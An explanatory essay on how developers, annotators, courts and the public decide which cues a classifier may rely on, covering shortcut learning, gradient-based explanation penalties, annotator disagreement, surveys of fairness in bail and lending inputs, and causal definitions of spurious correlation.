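# Who decides which reasons count as the right reasons for a model

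## What it means to be right for the right reasons

A classifier is a computer program that assigns labels to inputs, such as "cow" or "camel" to a photograph, or "benign" or "malignant" to a picture of a mole. In machine learning, developers collect correctly labeled examples, and a training algorithm adjusts the program, called a model, until its answers agree with the labels. The developers do not write the rule that leads from input to label, and many different rules can agree with the same labels. Some of these rules rely on features that most people would not accept as grounds for the answer, and a model that follows such a rule gives correct answers for the wrong reasons. Calling a reason wrong takes judgment, and researchers, doctors, courts and AI developers make that judgment in different ways.

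In the standard illustration, from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), a neural network learns to tell cows from camels in photographs. Most pictures of cows show green pastures and most pictures of camels show deserts, so the network can reach a low error by labeling green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel". It then fails on an easy picture of a cow on a sandy beach. This is a thought experiment, but it is based on an observation in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which tested a commercial image-tagging service on photographs of cows. For a cow on an alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels in one case included "water", "beach" and "seashore" but no animal. The paper's main experiment used wildlife cameras in the American Southwest, where a classifier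 got 19% of images wrong at the camera sites it had trained on and 41% wrong at new sites in the same region.

The background is not obviously a wrong reason for labelling a picture "cow", because grass does predict cows. In the example of Arjovsky and colleagues, 80% of the cow pictures from one country and 90% of those from another show pasture, so a rule that equates green with "cow" labels most cows correctly in both. The association partly reflects where cows live, since grazing cows stand on grassland and not in water, as Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. People also use context and react faster to an object in its expected setting, although their accuracy falls much less than a network's when the setting is missing. The background can also be easier to learn than the animal. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery*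 (2021) represents the cow example with a synthetic dataset in which the numbers that encode the background are about a hundred times as large as those that encode the animal.

Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious if people expect it to change between the data already collected and future data. The share of cows on pasture differs between their two countries, so it may differ again in a third. On this view, whether a correlation is spurious depends on where the model will be used. The colour of the ground will keep working for someone sorting an archive of pasture and desert photographs, but not for someone identifying animals on a beach with a phone. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2026) describes the example as a gap between the function the developer intended and the function that training produced, and calls the desirability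 of a correlation "a situated judgment".

### Which cues a model uses and which it should use

Whether a classifier uses the background is a factual question, but whether it should is a normative question about what people ought to permit, which no measurement of the classifier can answer alone. Discussions of shortcuts often fail to separate the two questions because nearly everyone agrees on the normative one in the cases that become famous.

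A cue is any information available to a model that could affect its output, such as a word, an image background or a user's stated opinion. A contextual cue lies outside the object or claim under judgment but is statistically related to the answer, as grass is to cows. A spurious cue predicts the answer in the data, but someone judges that the model should not rely on it. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a spurious cue and works on the training data. A rationale consists of the parts of an input that a person or a model marks as supporting an answer, such as the cow's head and legs but not the field.

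Geirhos and colleagues give a small example that separates the question of which rule a model learned from the question of which rule it should have learned. They trained a simple network to distinguish stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left and the moons in the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit those images perfectly: go by shape, go by location, or count the white pixels, since the moons were smaller. When the researchers moved the shapes around, the network's accuracy fell to chance, so it had learned location. But nothing in the training images makes shape the correct rule, and Geirhos and colleagues write that the choice of intended solution is "clearly in the eye of the beholder". They add that agreement with the human rule is not always the aim, since in medicine one may want a model that does better than people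 do.

One way to find out what a model uses is to change a cue and watch the output. Another is to compute the input gradient, which measures how quickly the output changes as each number in the input changes slightly. For an image, those numbers are pixel brightnesses, and a large gradient at a pixel means that a slight change there would shift the output. Input gradients take little computation, but they are imperfect evidence. In 2021 Shah, Jain and Netrapalli tested the common assumption that large input gradients pick out the features relevant to the task, and found that the gradients of ordinary image classifiers "may grossly violate" it. Gradients are also exact only for tiny changes, so they can mislead about large ones, such as swapping a pasture for a beach.

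### Writing the reasons into the training

*Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (Ross, 2018) retells a parable about learning from examples. A father stands with his son on a motorway bridge and calls out whenever a sports car passes. After ten minutes the boy says he has understood and points to an old red Volkswagen Beetle, explaining that all sports cars are red. The father's examples were all correct, but the boy had no explanation of what made them sports cars, and standard training leaves a model in the same position.

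In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) proposed a way to supply the missing part, and a lot of later work on shortcuts builds on it. They call a model accurate if most of its predictions are correct, but right for the right reasons only if its implicit rules "generalize well and conform to domain experts' knowledge about the problem".

That definition contains two tests: whether a rule generalizes, which one can check by running the model on new data, and whether it conforms to expert knowledge, which one has to ask experts. The cases that motivated the paper fail both, like the pneumonia model that treated asthma as a sign of low risk because asthmatic patients had received better care. But a rule can pass one test without passing the other. Bell and Wang give the example of the tides and the brightness of the night, which both depend on the phase of the moon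 and do not affect each other. A model that predicts the tide from moonlight would still predict fairly well, next year as well as this one, even though moonlight does not cause the tide. An oceanographer might accept that rule for forecasting but not as an explanation of the tides. A rule that relies only on a cue experts accept can also fail to generalize. A zoologist would count an animal's skin texture as evidence of what the animal is, yet Geirhos and colleagues show an image of a cat with the texture of an elephant that standard networks label "elephant".

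To train a model towards the right reasons, Ross and colleagues changed the loss function, the quantity that the training algorithm tries to make small. Theirs has three terms:

$$
L = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log p_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d} \left(A_{nd}\, g_{nd}\right)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_i \theta_i^2
$$

The first term, the right-answers term, is standard. In it, $y_{nk}$ is 1 if example $n$ belongs to class $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $p_{nk}$ is the probability the model gives to that class, so the term is larger when the model gives the correct label a lower probability. The last term, also standard, keeps the model's weights $\theta_i$ small, which favours smoother rules.

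The middle term, called the right-reasons term, is new. For each example $n$ and each position $d$ in the input (each pixel, for an image), it multiplies the input gradient $g_{nd}$ by $A_{nd}$ and squares the result. The gradient is the rate at which the sum of the model's log probabilities over all classes changes with the input value at that position. The annotation matrix $A$ has a one at each position marked irrelevant to the answer and a zero everywhere else, so the term penalizes the model only for being sensitive to positions marked irrelevant. The number $\lambda_1$ sets the size of the penalty.

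A person has to decide that the pasture gets ones in $A$ and the cow zeros, because the photographs and their labels don't determine this. If someone marked the cows instead, the same equation would push the network towards detecting landscapes. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), who built a related method, write in *Interpretations are Useful* that what the right reasons are "depends entirely on the practitioner deploying the model", and that wrong explanations yield a wrong model. The matrix only lists prohibitions, so an annotator can rule out grass without specifying what identifies a cow. Ross and colleagues considered forcing gradients to be large in relevant places, but decided against it because nobody knows in advance how large they should be.

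Developers normally choose a setting like $\lambda_1$, the strength of the penalty, by trying several values on held-out examples and keeping the most accurate. If those examples contain the same misleading cue, this procedure favors models that rely on it. Ross and colleagues therefore advise raising $\lambda_1$ until the right-answers and right-reasons terms are of similar size.

### What the penalty achieved

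One of their experiments used tiny images, five pixels by five, in four colours. In one class, the four corner pixels matched and the three pixels in the middle of the top row all differed. Images in the other class met neither condition. Either condition alone is enough to classify every image correctly. The network learned the corner rule every time until the researchers marked the corners as irrelevant and penalised it for relying on them. It then switched to the top-row rule. Neither rule is a better reason than the other, so the penalty moved the network from one accurate rule to another only because the researchers asked for the change.

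Decoy MNIST shows a use for the same technique. MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits, on which the network of Ross and colleagues reached 96% test accuracy. They then added a small grey square to a random corner of each image. In the training images, the shade of the square gave away the digit, from 255 on the brightness scale for a zero down to 30 for a nine. In the test images, the shade was random. The network scored 99.6% on the training images but 55% on the test images. When they marked the squares in $A$, test accuracy returned to about 96%, the level for ordinary digits. Rieger and colleagues later repeated the experiment with a different network and got a test accuracy of 60.1% without the penalty and 99.0% with it.

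This is strong evidence that the method can remove a cue that stays in a known place and has nothing to do with the digit. It does less well outside those conditions. When Rieger and colleagues gave each digit its own colour and then inverted the colours in the test images, accuracy was 0.2% both with and without the gradient penalty. Colour and shape occupy the same pixels, so a matrix that marks pixels cannot penalise the use of colour without also penalising the use of shape.

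Another weakness is that the penalty acts only at the training examples. Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) show in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* that a model can be insensitive to a forbidden cue at every training point and still depend on it between those points. In their harder decoy test, the decoy filled half the image and changed sides at random. Accuracy was 15.1% with ordinary training, 72.5% with the gradient penalty, and 96.9% with the penalty plus training on copies of each image with the irrelevant half altered. In *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025) address the weakness by penalizing the largest gradient anywhere in a small region around each example. They found that annotating a fifth of the training examples could be enough, and that the quality of the annotations mattered more than their number.

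Removing a cue can also make a model less accurate on some images. In a collection of skin images, coloured patches appear in about half the benign pictures and in none of the malignant ones, and standard networks learn to treat a patch as evidence that the image is benign. When Heo and colleagues applied the gradient penalty to the patches, accuracy on benign images without a patch rose from 55.9% to 67.1%, but accuracy on cancers fell from 79.6% to 63.2%. Part of the earlier accuracy on cancers probably came from the shortcut, since the absence of a patch had counted towards "malignant". But the penalty may also have suppressed useful cues. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, prove for simple linear models that some common penalties shrink the weight on real causes along with the weight on shortcuts. If a cause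 and a shortcut always occur together, a penalty that favours few cues may keep the shortcut and drop the cause. Someone then has to decide which is the cause, because the two can't be distinguished from the data.

### Leaving the choice to an expert

For cases where nobody knows beforehand what to put in $A$, Ross and colleagues offer a second method, find-another-explanation. It first trains a model with no annotations. It then finds the input positions where that model's gradients are largest (in most of their experiments, at least 67% of the maximum), marks them as irrelevant, and trains a new model to work without them. It repeats this, adding to the list each time, until accuracy drops or the explanations stop changing. This produces a set of models that give similar answers by different rules, and an expert chooses among them.

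On the five-by-five images, the procedure found the corner rule and then the top-row rule. After that it found nothing better than guessing, which is correct because no third rule exists. On Decoy MNIST, one repetition was enough to recover the ordinary accuracy, though by the last round some models had begun to use the grey squares again. Ross and colleagues also added measurements of iris flowers to medical records of breast tumours, so that the flower data predicted the diagnosis. The first model relied heavily on the flower data. Later models did worse in training but better on test records without it, although nobody had specified that irises are irrelevant to cancer.

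The procedure cannot rank the models. Ross and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that with enough of them, "hopefully at least one is right for the right reasons". The choice is easy with irises and tumours. It is harder with another of their datasets, a set of internet posts that a network sorted by whether they came from an atheist or a Christian forum. It seems fair that the network counted the words "church" and "service" towards Christianity, but not that it counted the number 13. The network also linked "freedom" with atheism and "friends" with Christianity, associations that Ross and colleagues call debatable. It is not clear what kind of expert would settle them, since a scholar of religion, a statistician and a member of either forum could each defend a different answer.

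Anyone who fills in $A$, or picks a model from such a set, needs a criterion for whether a cue may count, and three criteria recur in research, medicine and law. The causal criterion concerns how the cue and the answer come to be connected, and whether that connection would survive a change in circumstances. The legal criterion is whether the law allows a decision to be based on the cue, however well the cue predicts, and it is strictest about protected attributes such as race and sex. The expert criterion is whether people who know the subject would accept the cue as a reason for the answer.

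## What researchers, annotators and the public count as a good reason

Machine-learning researchers have to decide which cues are spurious whenever they write about shortcuts, so their papers are a good place to look for a criterion. Statisticians call a correlation spurious if it is not causal and arises by chance or because a third thing influences both variables. Bell and Wang checked whether machine-learning researchers use this definition. They searched an academic database for free-to-read papers that matched "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" or "shortcut" and had at least one citation, and found 713. They kept the 49 relevant papers from a random sample of 200 and added 16 frequently cited works from the bibliographies. They each coded these 65 papers independently, noting why the researchers treated a correlation as bad, and then agreed on a set of categories. They applied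 the categories to the 222 relevant papers among the remaining 513, which brought the total to 287.

Only 12 of the 287 papers used a causal definition. The others mainly appealed to four different grounds:

| Ground | A model should use only correlations that... | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalizability | hold in data it has not seen | 126 | 44% |
| Relevance | bear on the task | 104 | 36% |
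| Harmfulness | are not socially or ethically harmful | 80 | 28% |
| Human-likeness | a person would use for the same task | 53 | 18% |
| Causal definition | reflect a cause | 12 | 4% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one paper can use several grounds. They are approximate, since many researchers never define spuriousness outright and Bell and Wang had to infer the ground from the motivation given for the method. But the gap between 4% and 44% is probably too wide to be explained by how they coded the papers.

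Researchers seldom have to choose between the grounds, because a bad enough cue fails on all of them. Bell and Wang's example is a pneumonia model that relied on a metal token in the corner of chest X-rays. The token is irrelevant to the lungs, its position differs between hospitals, no doctor would use it, and a misdiagnosis could hurt someone. In less extreme cases the grounds can conflict, and each leaves part of the decision to a person's judgment.

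Which parts of an image count as relevant depends on the task, which is set by whoever wrote the labels. ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, has a class for the tench, a freshwater fish. One of its pictures shows a person posing with a tench they have just caught. The available labels include "sturgeon" and "scuba diver" but not "angler" or "person", so only the pixels of the fish count as relevant. The photographer might have said that the picture was of the angler. If someone added "angler" to the labels, the person's pose would become relevant.

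Generalizability can be measured, but the result depends on the choice of test data, so it is less objective than it looks. No correlation holds in every conceivable dataset, so requiring a rule to work everywhere would make every correlation spurious. Researchers therefore ask for rules that keep working under "natural" shifts or "real-world" conditions, but rarely specify which ones. Photographs from another city and from another continent both count as natural shifts, and a cue may work on one set and fail on the other. Bell and Wang mention a proposal to let parties with different interests, such as developers and users, define the tests.

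Anyone who wants a model to see as people do has to choose which people it should resemble. Psychologists have drawn most of their participants from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies, and Bell and Wang cite evidence that some findings about visual perception differ substantially in other societies.

Harm as a ground for rejecting a correlation leaves a lot open, as two cases show. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, 95% of the people with blond hair are women, and models trained to recognize hair colour tend to use gender as well. Researchers treat this correlation as spurious because gender is a protected attribute, though a wrong guess about hair colour is unlikely to do much damage. In software that detects abusive posts, words such as "gay" and "lesbian" are stable predictors of abuse because abusers target these groups, but a filter that relies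 on them will also flag harmless posts in which people mention their identity. A researcher who cared about harm would object to the identity words first, whereas one who cared only about whether a correlation persists in new data could keep them and would have to drop gender from the hair-colour model only if the proportions changed.

### Whose rationales the models match

Human-likeness is the easiest ground to test experimentally. Researchers ask people to mark the words that support an answer, then compare those words with the ones that mattered most to a model. Most such comparisons assume a single human rationale for each text. In *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (2023), Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard dropped that assumption and asked whether models match some groups' rationales better than others'.

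The researchers recruited annotators in six groups, combining three ethnic categories (Black or African American, Latino or Hispanic, and White) with two age bands (under 36 and over 37). After exclusions, they had 744 people and 7,458 annotations. The texts came from DynaSent and SST-2, where the task is to decide whether a review is positive or negative, and CoS-E, which consists of multiple-choice questions about common sense. Each person saw about ten texts, chose an answer for each and marked the words that supported it. Earlier projects had usually supplied the correct answer and asked annotators to justify it, so they had to explain a choice they might not have made.

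To compare two sets of marked words, Jakobsen and colleagues used a score called token-F1. It combines precision $P$, the share of the model's words that the person also marked, with recall $R$, the share of the person's words that the model also picked:

$$
F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}
$$

One of the CoS-E questions asks where you would find people standing in a line outside, and the expected answer is "bus depot". Suppose a person marks the five words "standing in a line outside" and the model's top three words are "people", "standing" and "line". The two selections share two words, so precision is 2/3, recall is 2/5 and the score is 0.5. Scores range from 0 for rationales with no word in common to 1 for identical rationales, and the final figure is the average over all the texts. Jakobsen and colleagues also used a stricter measure, which gives a text 1 if the shared words make up at least half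 of all the words chosen by either the person or the model, and 0 otherwise. The bus-depot example would score 0 because only two of the six chosen words are shared.

The comparison covered only texts on which all six annotators had chosen the same answer, because people who disagree about the answer will mark different words. That left 209 of 480 texts in DynaSent, 152 of 263 in SST-2 and 161 of 500 in CoS-E. Even on these, the annotators often marked different words. On average, White annotators' rationales were closer to everyone else's and young Black annotators' were further away, especially for reviews. Each group had only one annotator per text, so a difference on a single text could just be a difference between two individuals, and the group pattern is visible only in averages.

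Jakobsen and colleagues then trained 16 language models on the same tasks. On the reviews, the models' rationales were closer to those of older annotators than to those of younger ones within each ethnic group, except for young White annotators on SST-2. The common-sense questions showed no large group differences. Averaged over the 16 models, the token-F1 score was 0.29 and the gap between the best-matched and worst-matched group was 0.054, which is small in absolute terms but nearly a fifth of the average score. A model that gave the same answers as a group did not necessarily rely on the same words, so checking accuracy for each group would not have revealed the difference.

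Larger models were somewhat more accurate, but their rationales mostly matched people's less well. The gap between groups didn't grow or shrink with model size. Jakobsen and colleagues conclude that models will probably be less robust for the groups whose rationales they match poorly. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and a model can be reliable even when its rationales differ from the words a person marked.

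The findings about models are also less secure than the findings about people. The 16 models are from the BERT family and its relatives, which classify text rather than write it and are far smaller and older than the systems most people now use. The models' rationales came from two attribution methods, which estimate how much each word contributed to an output. Attention rollout adds up how strongly the model's layers attend to each word, while layer-wise relevance propagation traces the output backwards through the network. The two methods often disagree about the same prediction. With attention rollout, larger models matched human rationales less closely on all three datasets. With relevance propagation, the match fell significantly with model size only on DynaSent, and it rose on CoS-E. A poor match may therefore mean that the model used different words from the annotators, or only that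 the method misidentified the words the model used.

The ethnic categories were also hard to apply. Many people whom the recruitment platform listed as Latino or Hispanic described themselves as White in the survey. Jakobsen and colleagues replaced participants whose answers did not match, but noted that the mismatches were not necessarily errors, because people can belong to more than one group.

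### Disagreement among annotators

Later studies support the finding that people who give the same answer often have different reasons for it. In *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied a task in which annotators decide whether a claim follows from a passage, conflicts with it, or is left open by it. The annotators also explained their decisions in writing, and the researchers sorted the explanations into eight kinds of reasoning, such as noting that the passage never mentions something or drawing on general knowledge about the world.

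In one dataset, the overlap in four annotators' kinds of reasoning, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.62 for the 22% of items that all four labeled the same way and 0.54 for the fifth of items that split them across all three labels. So agreement on the answer is weak evidence of agreement on the reason. Annotators also differed in how often they used each kind of reasoning. One drew on inferences from world knowledge in 54% of explanations and another in 16%, although they had worked on largely the same items.

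The reason can also stay the same while the answer changes. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) describes an annotator who judged a claim about Colorado once against a text and once against a picture. Both times the explanation was about whether the scene could be shown to be in Colorado, but the annotator first chose "neutral" and then "contradiction". The disagreement is about what a label means, though someone who looked only at the labels would think it was about the evidence.

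These results create a practical problem for anyone who trains a model on human rationales. The right-reasons penalty of Ross and colleagues takes a single annotation matrix, so if three annotators mark different words, somebody has to combine their marks. The usual solution is a majority vote, which discards any word that only one of the three marked. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in hate speech detection, where people's values affect what they find offensive. For about 20,000 English posts with three annotators each, agreement was 0.42 on the labels and 0.49 on the words, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. For about 7,000 Brazilian Instagram comments with two expert annotators each, the figures were 0.75 and 0.62.

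Muscato and colleagues compared majority votes with alternatives, such as keeping every word that any annotator marked or weighting each word by how many people marked it. They conclude that graded rationales like the latter generally work better, but the results vary. With one training method, graded rationales raised the token-F1 score on the English posts from 0.65 to 0.68 but lowered it on the Brazilian comments from 0.75 to 0.66. The score measures how well the model's words match the majority's, so it favours the majority vote. Anyone evaluating a model that preserves disagreement first has to decide whether a minority's reasons count as correct.

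Some variation is error, and researchers can look for it without relying on a vote. *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (2026) describes a dataset in which four annotators labelled about 500 items and wrote a sentence to justify each label. In a second round, all four judged whether each of the 1,933 justifications, including their own, plausibly supported its label. An annotator can then reject a label but accept that someone else had a reasonable ground for it, or withdraw a justification of their own. This is similar to how the expert criterion works in a profession, where colleagues can accept reasoning they would not have chosen. But the panel had only four people, and the procedure does not settle who should be on it.

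### Which inputs the public thinks are fair

When a model helps decide whether someone goes to jail or gets a loan, the people affected have a stake in its reasons. *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known survey of their views. It concerned COMPAS, a commercial program that some American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will commit another crime, based on a long questionnaire. The researchers told 576 Americans that judges in a Florida county were using such a program for bail decisions, and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 how fair it was to use each of ten kinds of information.

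The 196 respondents from Amazon's crowdworking platform answered as follows, with ratings of 5 to 7 counted as fair and 1 to 3 as unfair:

| Information about the defendant | Mean rating | Fair | Unfair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current charges | 6.38 | 95% | 3% |
| Own criminal history | 6.37 | 94% | 3% |
| Substance abuse | 4.84 | 68% | 24% |
| Stability of employment and housing | 4.49 | 62% | 29% |
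| Personality | 3.87 | 46% | 44% |
| Attitudes to crime | 3.63 | 40% | 51% |
| Safety of the neighbourhood | 3.14 | 30% | 64% |
| Criminal history of family and friends | 2.78 | 26% | 67% |
| Social life and free time | 2.70 | 23% | 70% |
| Education and behaviour at school | 2.70 | 21% | 71% |

The other 380 respondents, whom a survey firm recruited to resemble the US population, ranked the inputs in a similar order but agreed with each other less. Respondents came close to consensus only on the charges and the defendant's own record. Most people objected to half of the inputs, although none of the ten is a protected attribute.

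Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also studied why people objected. They proposed eight properties that might matter. An input could be reliable, relevant, private, or something a person can choose to change. It could cause the outcome, create a vicious cycle, harm protected groups, or result from membership of such a group. In a pilot survey, respondents picked their reasons from this list, and fewer than 3% chose "other". They chose relevance in 74% of responses, and they chose reliability and causing the outcome in more than 40% each.

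In the main survey, respondents rated each input on all eight properties as well as on fairness. A single statistical model predicted from someone's property ratings whether they would call the input fair, with 88% accuracy in the crowdworker sample. Always guessing "fair" would have been right in 57% of cases. Relevance had the largest effect. Each extra point on the relevance scale multiplied the odds of a "fair" judgment by 2.47, compared with 1.29 for how far the input was seen to cause the outcome and 1.27 for reliability. The two properties about discrimination had no significant effect.

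Grgić-Hlača and colleagues argue that people weigh the properties in similar ways and disagree mainly about which inputs have them, since one formula worked for most respondents. People disagreed most about causes. On a scale where 1 means everyone gave the same rating and 0 means ratings were spread evenly, agreement on the causal properties was below 0.5 for every input, and it was below 0.2 for the two causal properties that concern discrimination. This is a difficulty for the causal criterion, because people who accept it in principle may still disagree about what causes what. But there is some reason for hope, since data can in principle settle whether having friends with criminal records makes a person more likely to reoffend.

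This argument is weaker than it looks, because its most important property, relevance, is not purely factual. Respondents rated whether an input "is relevant for making this decision", and someone who thinks a court should not consider school grades may call them irrelevant for that reason. Part of the formula's accuracy would then come from predicting a moral judgment with a reworded version of the same judgment. The researchers checked whether the fairness question influenced the property ratings by giving a separate group only the property questions, and the ratings were nearly the same. That rules out an effect of the fairness question, but people's moral views may still shape what they find relevant.

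*Which Data Fairly Differentiate?* (Kiviat, 2021) reports a nationally representative American survey in which respondents rated how fair it was for car insurers and lenders to use credit scores, web browsing history, changes of address and other data. Predictive accuracy was not a sufficient reason for these respondents, who drew strong moral distinctions between types of data even when told that the data predicted insurance claims or loan defaults. In their own words, they asked whether the data had a logical connection to the outcome, and whether a category grouped together morally different people, such as someone who missed a payment through carelessness and someone who missed one after losing a job.

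Surveys like these show which reasons people accept, but they cannot by themselves establish which reasons people ought to accept. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues say that the shared formula they found is not "objectively true" and probably depends on culture. Getting from a survey to a rule requires another premise. One candidate is the democratic premise that people who live under a decision procedure should have a say in the reasons it relies on. Another is that careful moral judgments by many people are evidence about what is right. The choice affects whom to ask, because the democratic premise gives special weight to defendants and their families, while the other favours people who are well informed and have nothing to gain.

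A systematic review, *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), found 39 empirical studies, of which 23 took place in the United States and 11 concerned criminal justice. Few respondents have first-hand knowledge of the decisions they rate. *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (Grgić-Hlača, Weller and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 329 Americans about bail decisions and found that 15% had attended a bail hearing and 8% had worked or trained in law or a crime-related field. Fairness ratings varied with both experience of such decisions and political views. Left-leaning respondents generally gave every input a lower rating, but respondents across the political spectrum ranked the inputs in a consistent order. A committee of liberals and a committee of conservatives might therefore agree that criminal history is a better ground than age but disagree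 about whether to allow age at all.

Political disagreement is sharper when a model uses group membership on purpose. In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) presented 1,193 Americans with an algorithm that recommended applicants for job interviews or defendants for release on bail. In three versions, the algorithm treated all groups equally, favoured groups that had suffered discrimination, or favoured groups that had been privileged. A fourth version gave no information about how the algorithm treated groups. Participants of all political leanings preferred equal treatment and condemned the algorithm that favoured the privileged.

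Participants disagreed about the policy that favoured disadvantaged groups. For hiring, liberals rated it as highly as equal treatment, while conservatives rated it as low as favouring the privileged. For bail, the clearest division was by race, with White participants more critical than others. The experiment tested whole policies rather than single cues, but it bears on the choice of cues because an algorithm needs some information about who belongs to a group in order to favour it. Whether race counts as a legitimate cue therefore depends on how the model uses it.

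Lima and colleagues suggest that people disagree about such algorithms because they disagree about who is disadvantaged, and liberals did name more groups when asked. This resembles the 2018 finding that moral disagreements come from different beliefs about the facts. If different beliefs fully explained the disagreement, information about disadvantage should reduce it. Some participants first read two paragraphs about past and continuing discrimination in hiring or bail, but this had no significant effect on their ratings of any algorithm. However, the text did not name the groups, so it offered little evidence to a reader who doubted that a particular group was disadvantaged. A fairer test would present evidence about specific groups, or about the causal links that respondents to the COMPAS survey disagreed about.

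### When a model argues for its answer

All of these methods treat human judgment as a standard outside the model. This is harder to defend when people judge after reading what a model has written. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) tested how far a model's arguments can sway people on common-sense questions, which need no expertise. One question was where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the correct answer was the bedroom. The language model GPT-4o wrote an argument for this answer (a bedroom is quiet and private) and one against it (in many households people share bedrooms). It did the same for 200 answers to 100 questions, with half of the answers correct and half wrong.

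People then rated how plausible each answer was, from 1 for "impossible" to 5 for "very likely", after reading the argument for it, the argument against it, or both. Five people rated each combination, for a total of 3,000 ratings. The researchers compared these with ratings from an earlier study in which people saw no argument. An argument against a correct answer lowered its average rating by 1.39 points in one set of questions and 1.08 in the other. An argument for a wrong answer raised its rating by 0.47 and 0.45.

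Oddly, arguments in favour of correct answers lowered those answers' ratings, by 0.26 and 0.44 points. Palta and colleagues suggest that when someone bothers to argue that an obvious answer is plausible, readers begin to doubt that it is obvious. But supportive arguments also raised the ratings of wrong answers, so the new raters may just have avoided the extremes of the scale more than the earlier ones did. Comparing the new raters with each other avoids this problem. Those who had read the argument for an answer rated it between 0.6 and 1.1 points higher, on average, than those who had read the argument against it. The questions and answers were identical, and the arguments contained no new evidence about the situation, only possibilities that anyone could have thought of.

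People can be right to change their minds when an argument reminds them of something they had overlooked. But here the same model pushed people in opposite directions about the same answers, so at least some of them ended up further from the truth. The participants were English speakers in the United States, and GPT-4o is an old model, but there is little reason to expect newer ones to be less persuasive. The annotators of Jakobsen and colleagues marked their words without seeing any model's output, so it could not sway them. When a developer shows people a model's explanation and asks whether the reasoning is acceptable, their answer depends partly on how well the model argues.

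## Causal definitions of a spurious cue

Whether one thing causes another does not depend on whom you ask, so a causal definition of a spurious cue might avoid the disagreements that arise in surveys. Only 4% of the papers that Bell and Wang reviewed used a causal definition, although it is close to what statisticians mean by "spurious". Since 2021, language model researchers have tried to make this definition precise, but they disagree about how to treat ordinary words such as "delicious" and "not".

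### Correlation, confounding and intervention

Two things are correlated if knowing one helps you predict the other. In *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021) give the example of an online forum where each post carries a male or female icon. The managers want to know whether the icon affects how many likes a post gets. Suppose the male icon is the default, only experienced users change it, and experienced users write more popular posts. Posts with a female icon will then get more likes even if no reader notices the icons. Experience is a confounder, a variable that influences both of the things being studied.

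Suppose newcomers' posts get 4 likes each and experienced users' posts get 10, whatever the icon. Newcomers write 100 posts, all with the male icon, and experienced users write 100, half with each icon. Posts with the female icon then average 10 likes, and posts with the male icon average 6. If the forum instead picks every icon by tossing a coin, posts with either icon come from the same mix of users and average 7 likes.

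Tossing the coin is an intervention, meaning that someone sets a variable from outside and lets everything else run as before. Causal theorists write this with the do-operator. $P(Y \mid X = x)$ is the probability of $Y$ among the cases where $X$ equals $x$, whereas $P(Y \mid do(X = x))$ is the probability of $Y$ if someone sets $X$ to $x$. If $X$ and $Y$ are correlated only because of a confounder, the first probability varies with $x$ but the second does not.

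A causal graph records which variables influence which, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. The forum's graph has arrows from experience to the icon and from experience to likes, but none from the icon to likes. Shortcuts can arise in the same way. In another example from Feder and colleagues, a classifier reads medical records from several hospitals that differ in how common a disease is and in how their doctors format notes. The formatting predicts the disease across all the records but not within any single hospital.

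### Treating every word as spurious

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) make the simplest proposal, which needs no causal graph. In *Competency Problems*, they argue that no single word should carry information about the label by itself in a task that requires understanding language. If there are two equally common labels, $P(y \mid x_i)$ should be 0.5 for every word $x_i$, and they count any departure from 0.5 as a spurious correlation. For example, "amazing" is more common in positive film reviews, but a competent speaker knows that it can follow a negation or be sarcastic, and would not judge a review by that word alone.

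To explain how such correlations get into datasets, they imagine a person who thinks up examples and discards some of them. If the person discards negative examples containing word $i$ with probability $r_i$, the share of positive examples among the remaining examples with that word is $1/(2 - r_i)$. Discarding half of the negative examples with the word raises this share from one half to two thirds. Collecting more examples in the same way does not lower it.

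Gardner and colleagues turned this into a statistical test and applied it to SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The three labels are equally common, so the expected share for each is a third. A word that appears 100 times fails the test if it occurs with one label more than about 57% of the time. For a word that appears 10,000 times, the threshold is about 36%. Many words failed, including "for", "to", "there" and "near". The correlations also affected a model trained on the data. When given a single word as input, the model assigned the associated label a probability 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the most strongly correlated words than for the least correlated ones. One-word inputs are unrealistic, so this only roughly measures the effect in real sentences.

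The test is easy to run, but it flags so many cues that developers can't use it to decide which ones to worry about. Gardner and colleagues also concede that relying on the word "amazing" is useful for classifying film reviews accurately, and is a "red herring" only if the goal is a machine that understands how people express sentiment. So the definition depends on a purpose and on an idea of what a competent speaker would do, which is close to the expert criterion.

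### Counterfactual invariance

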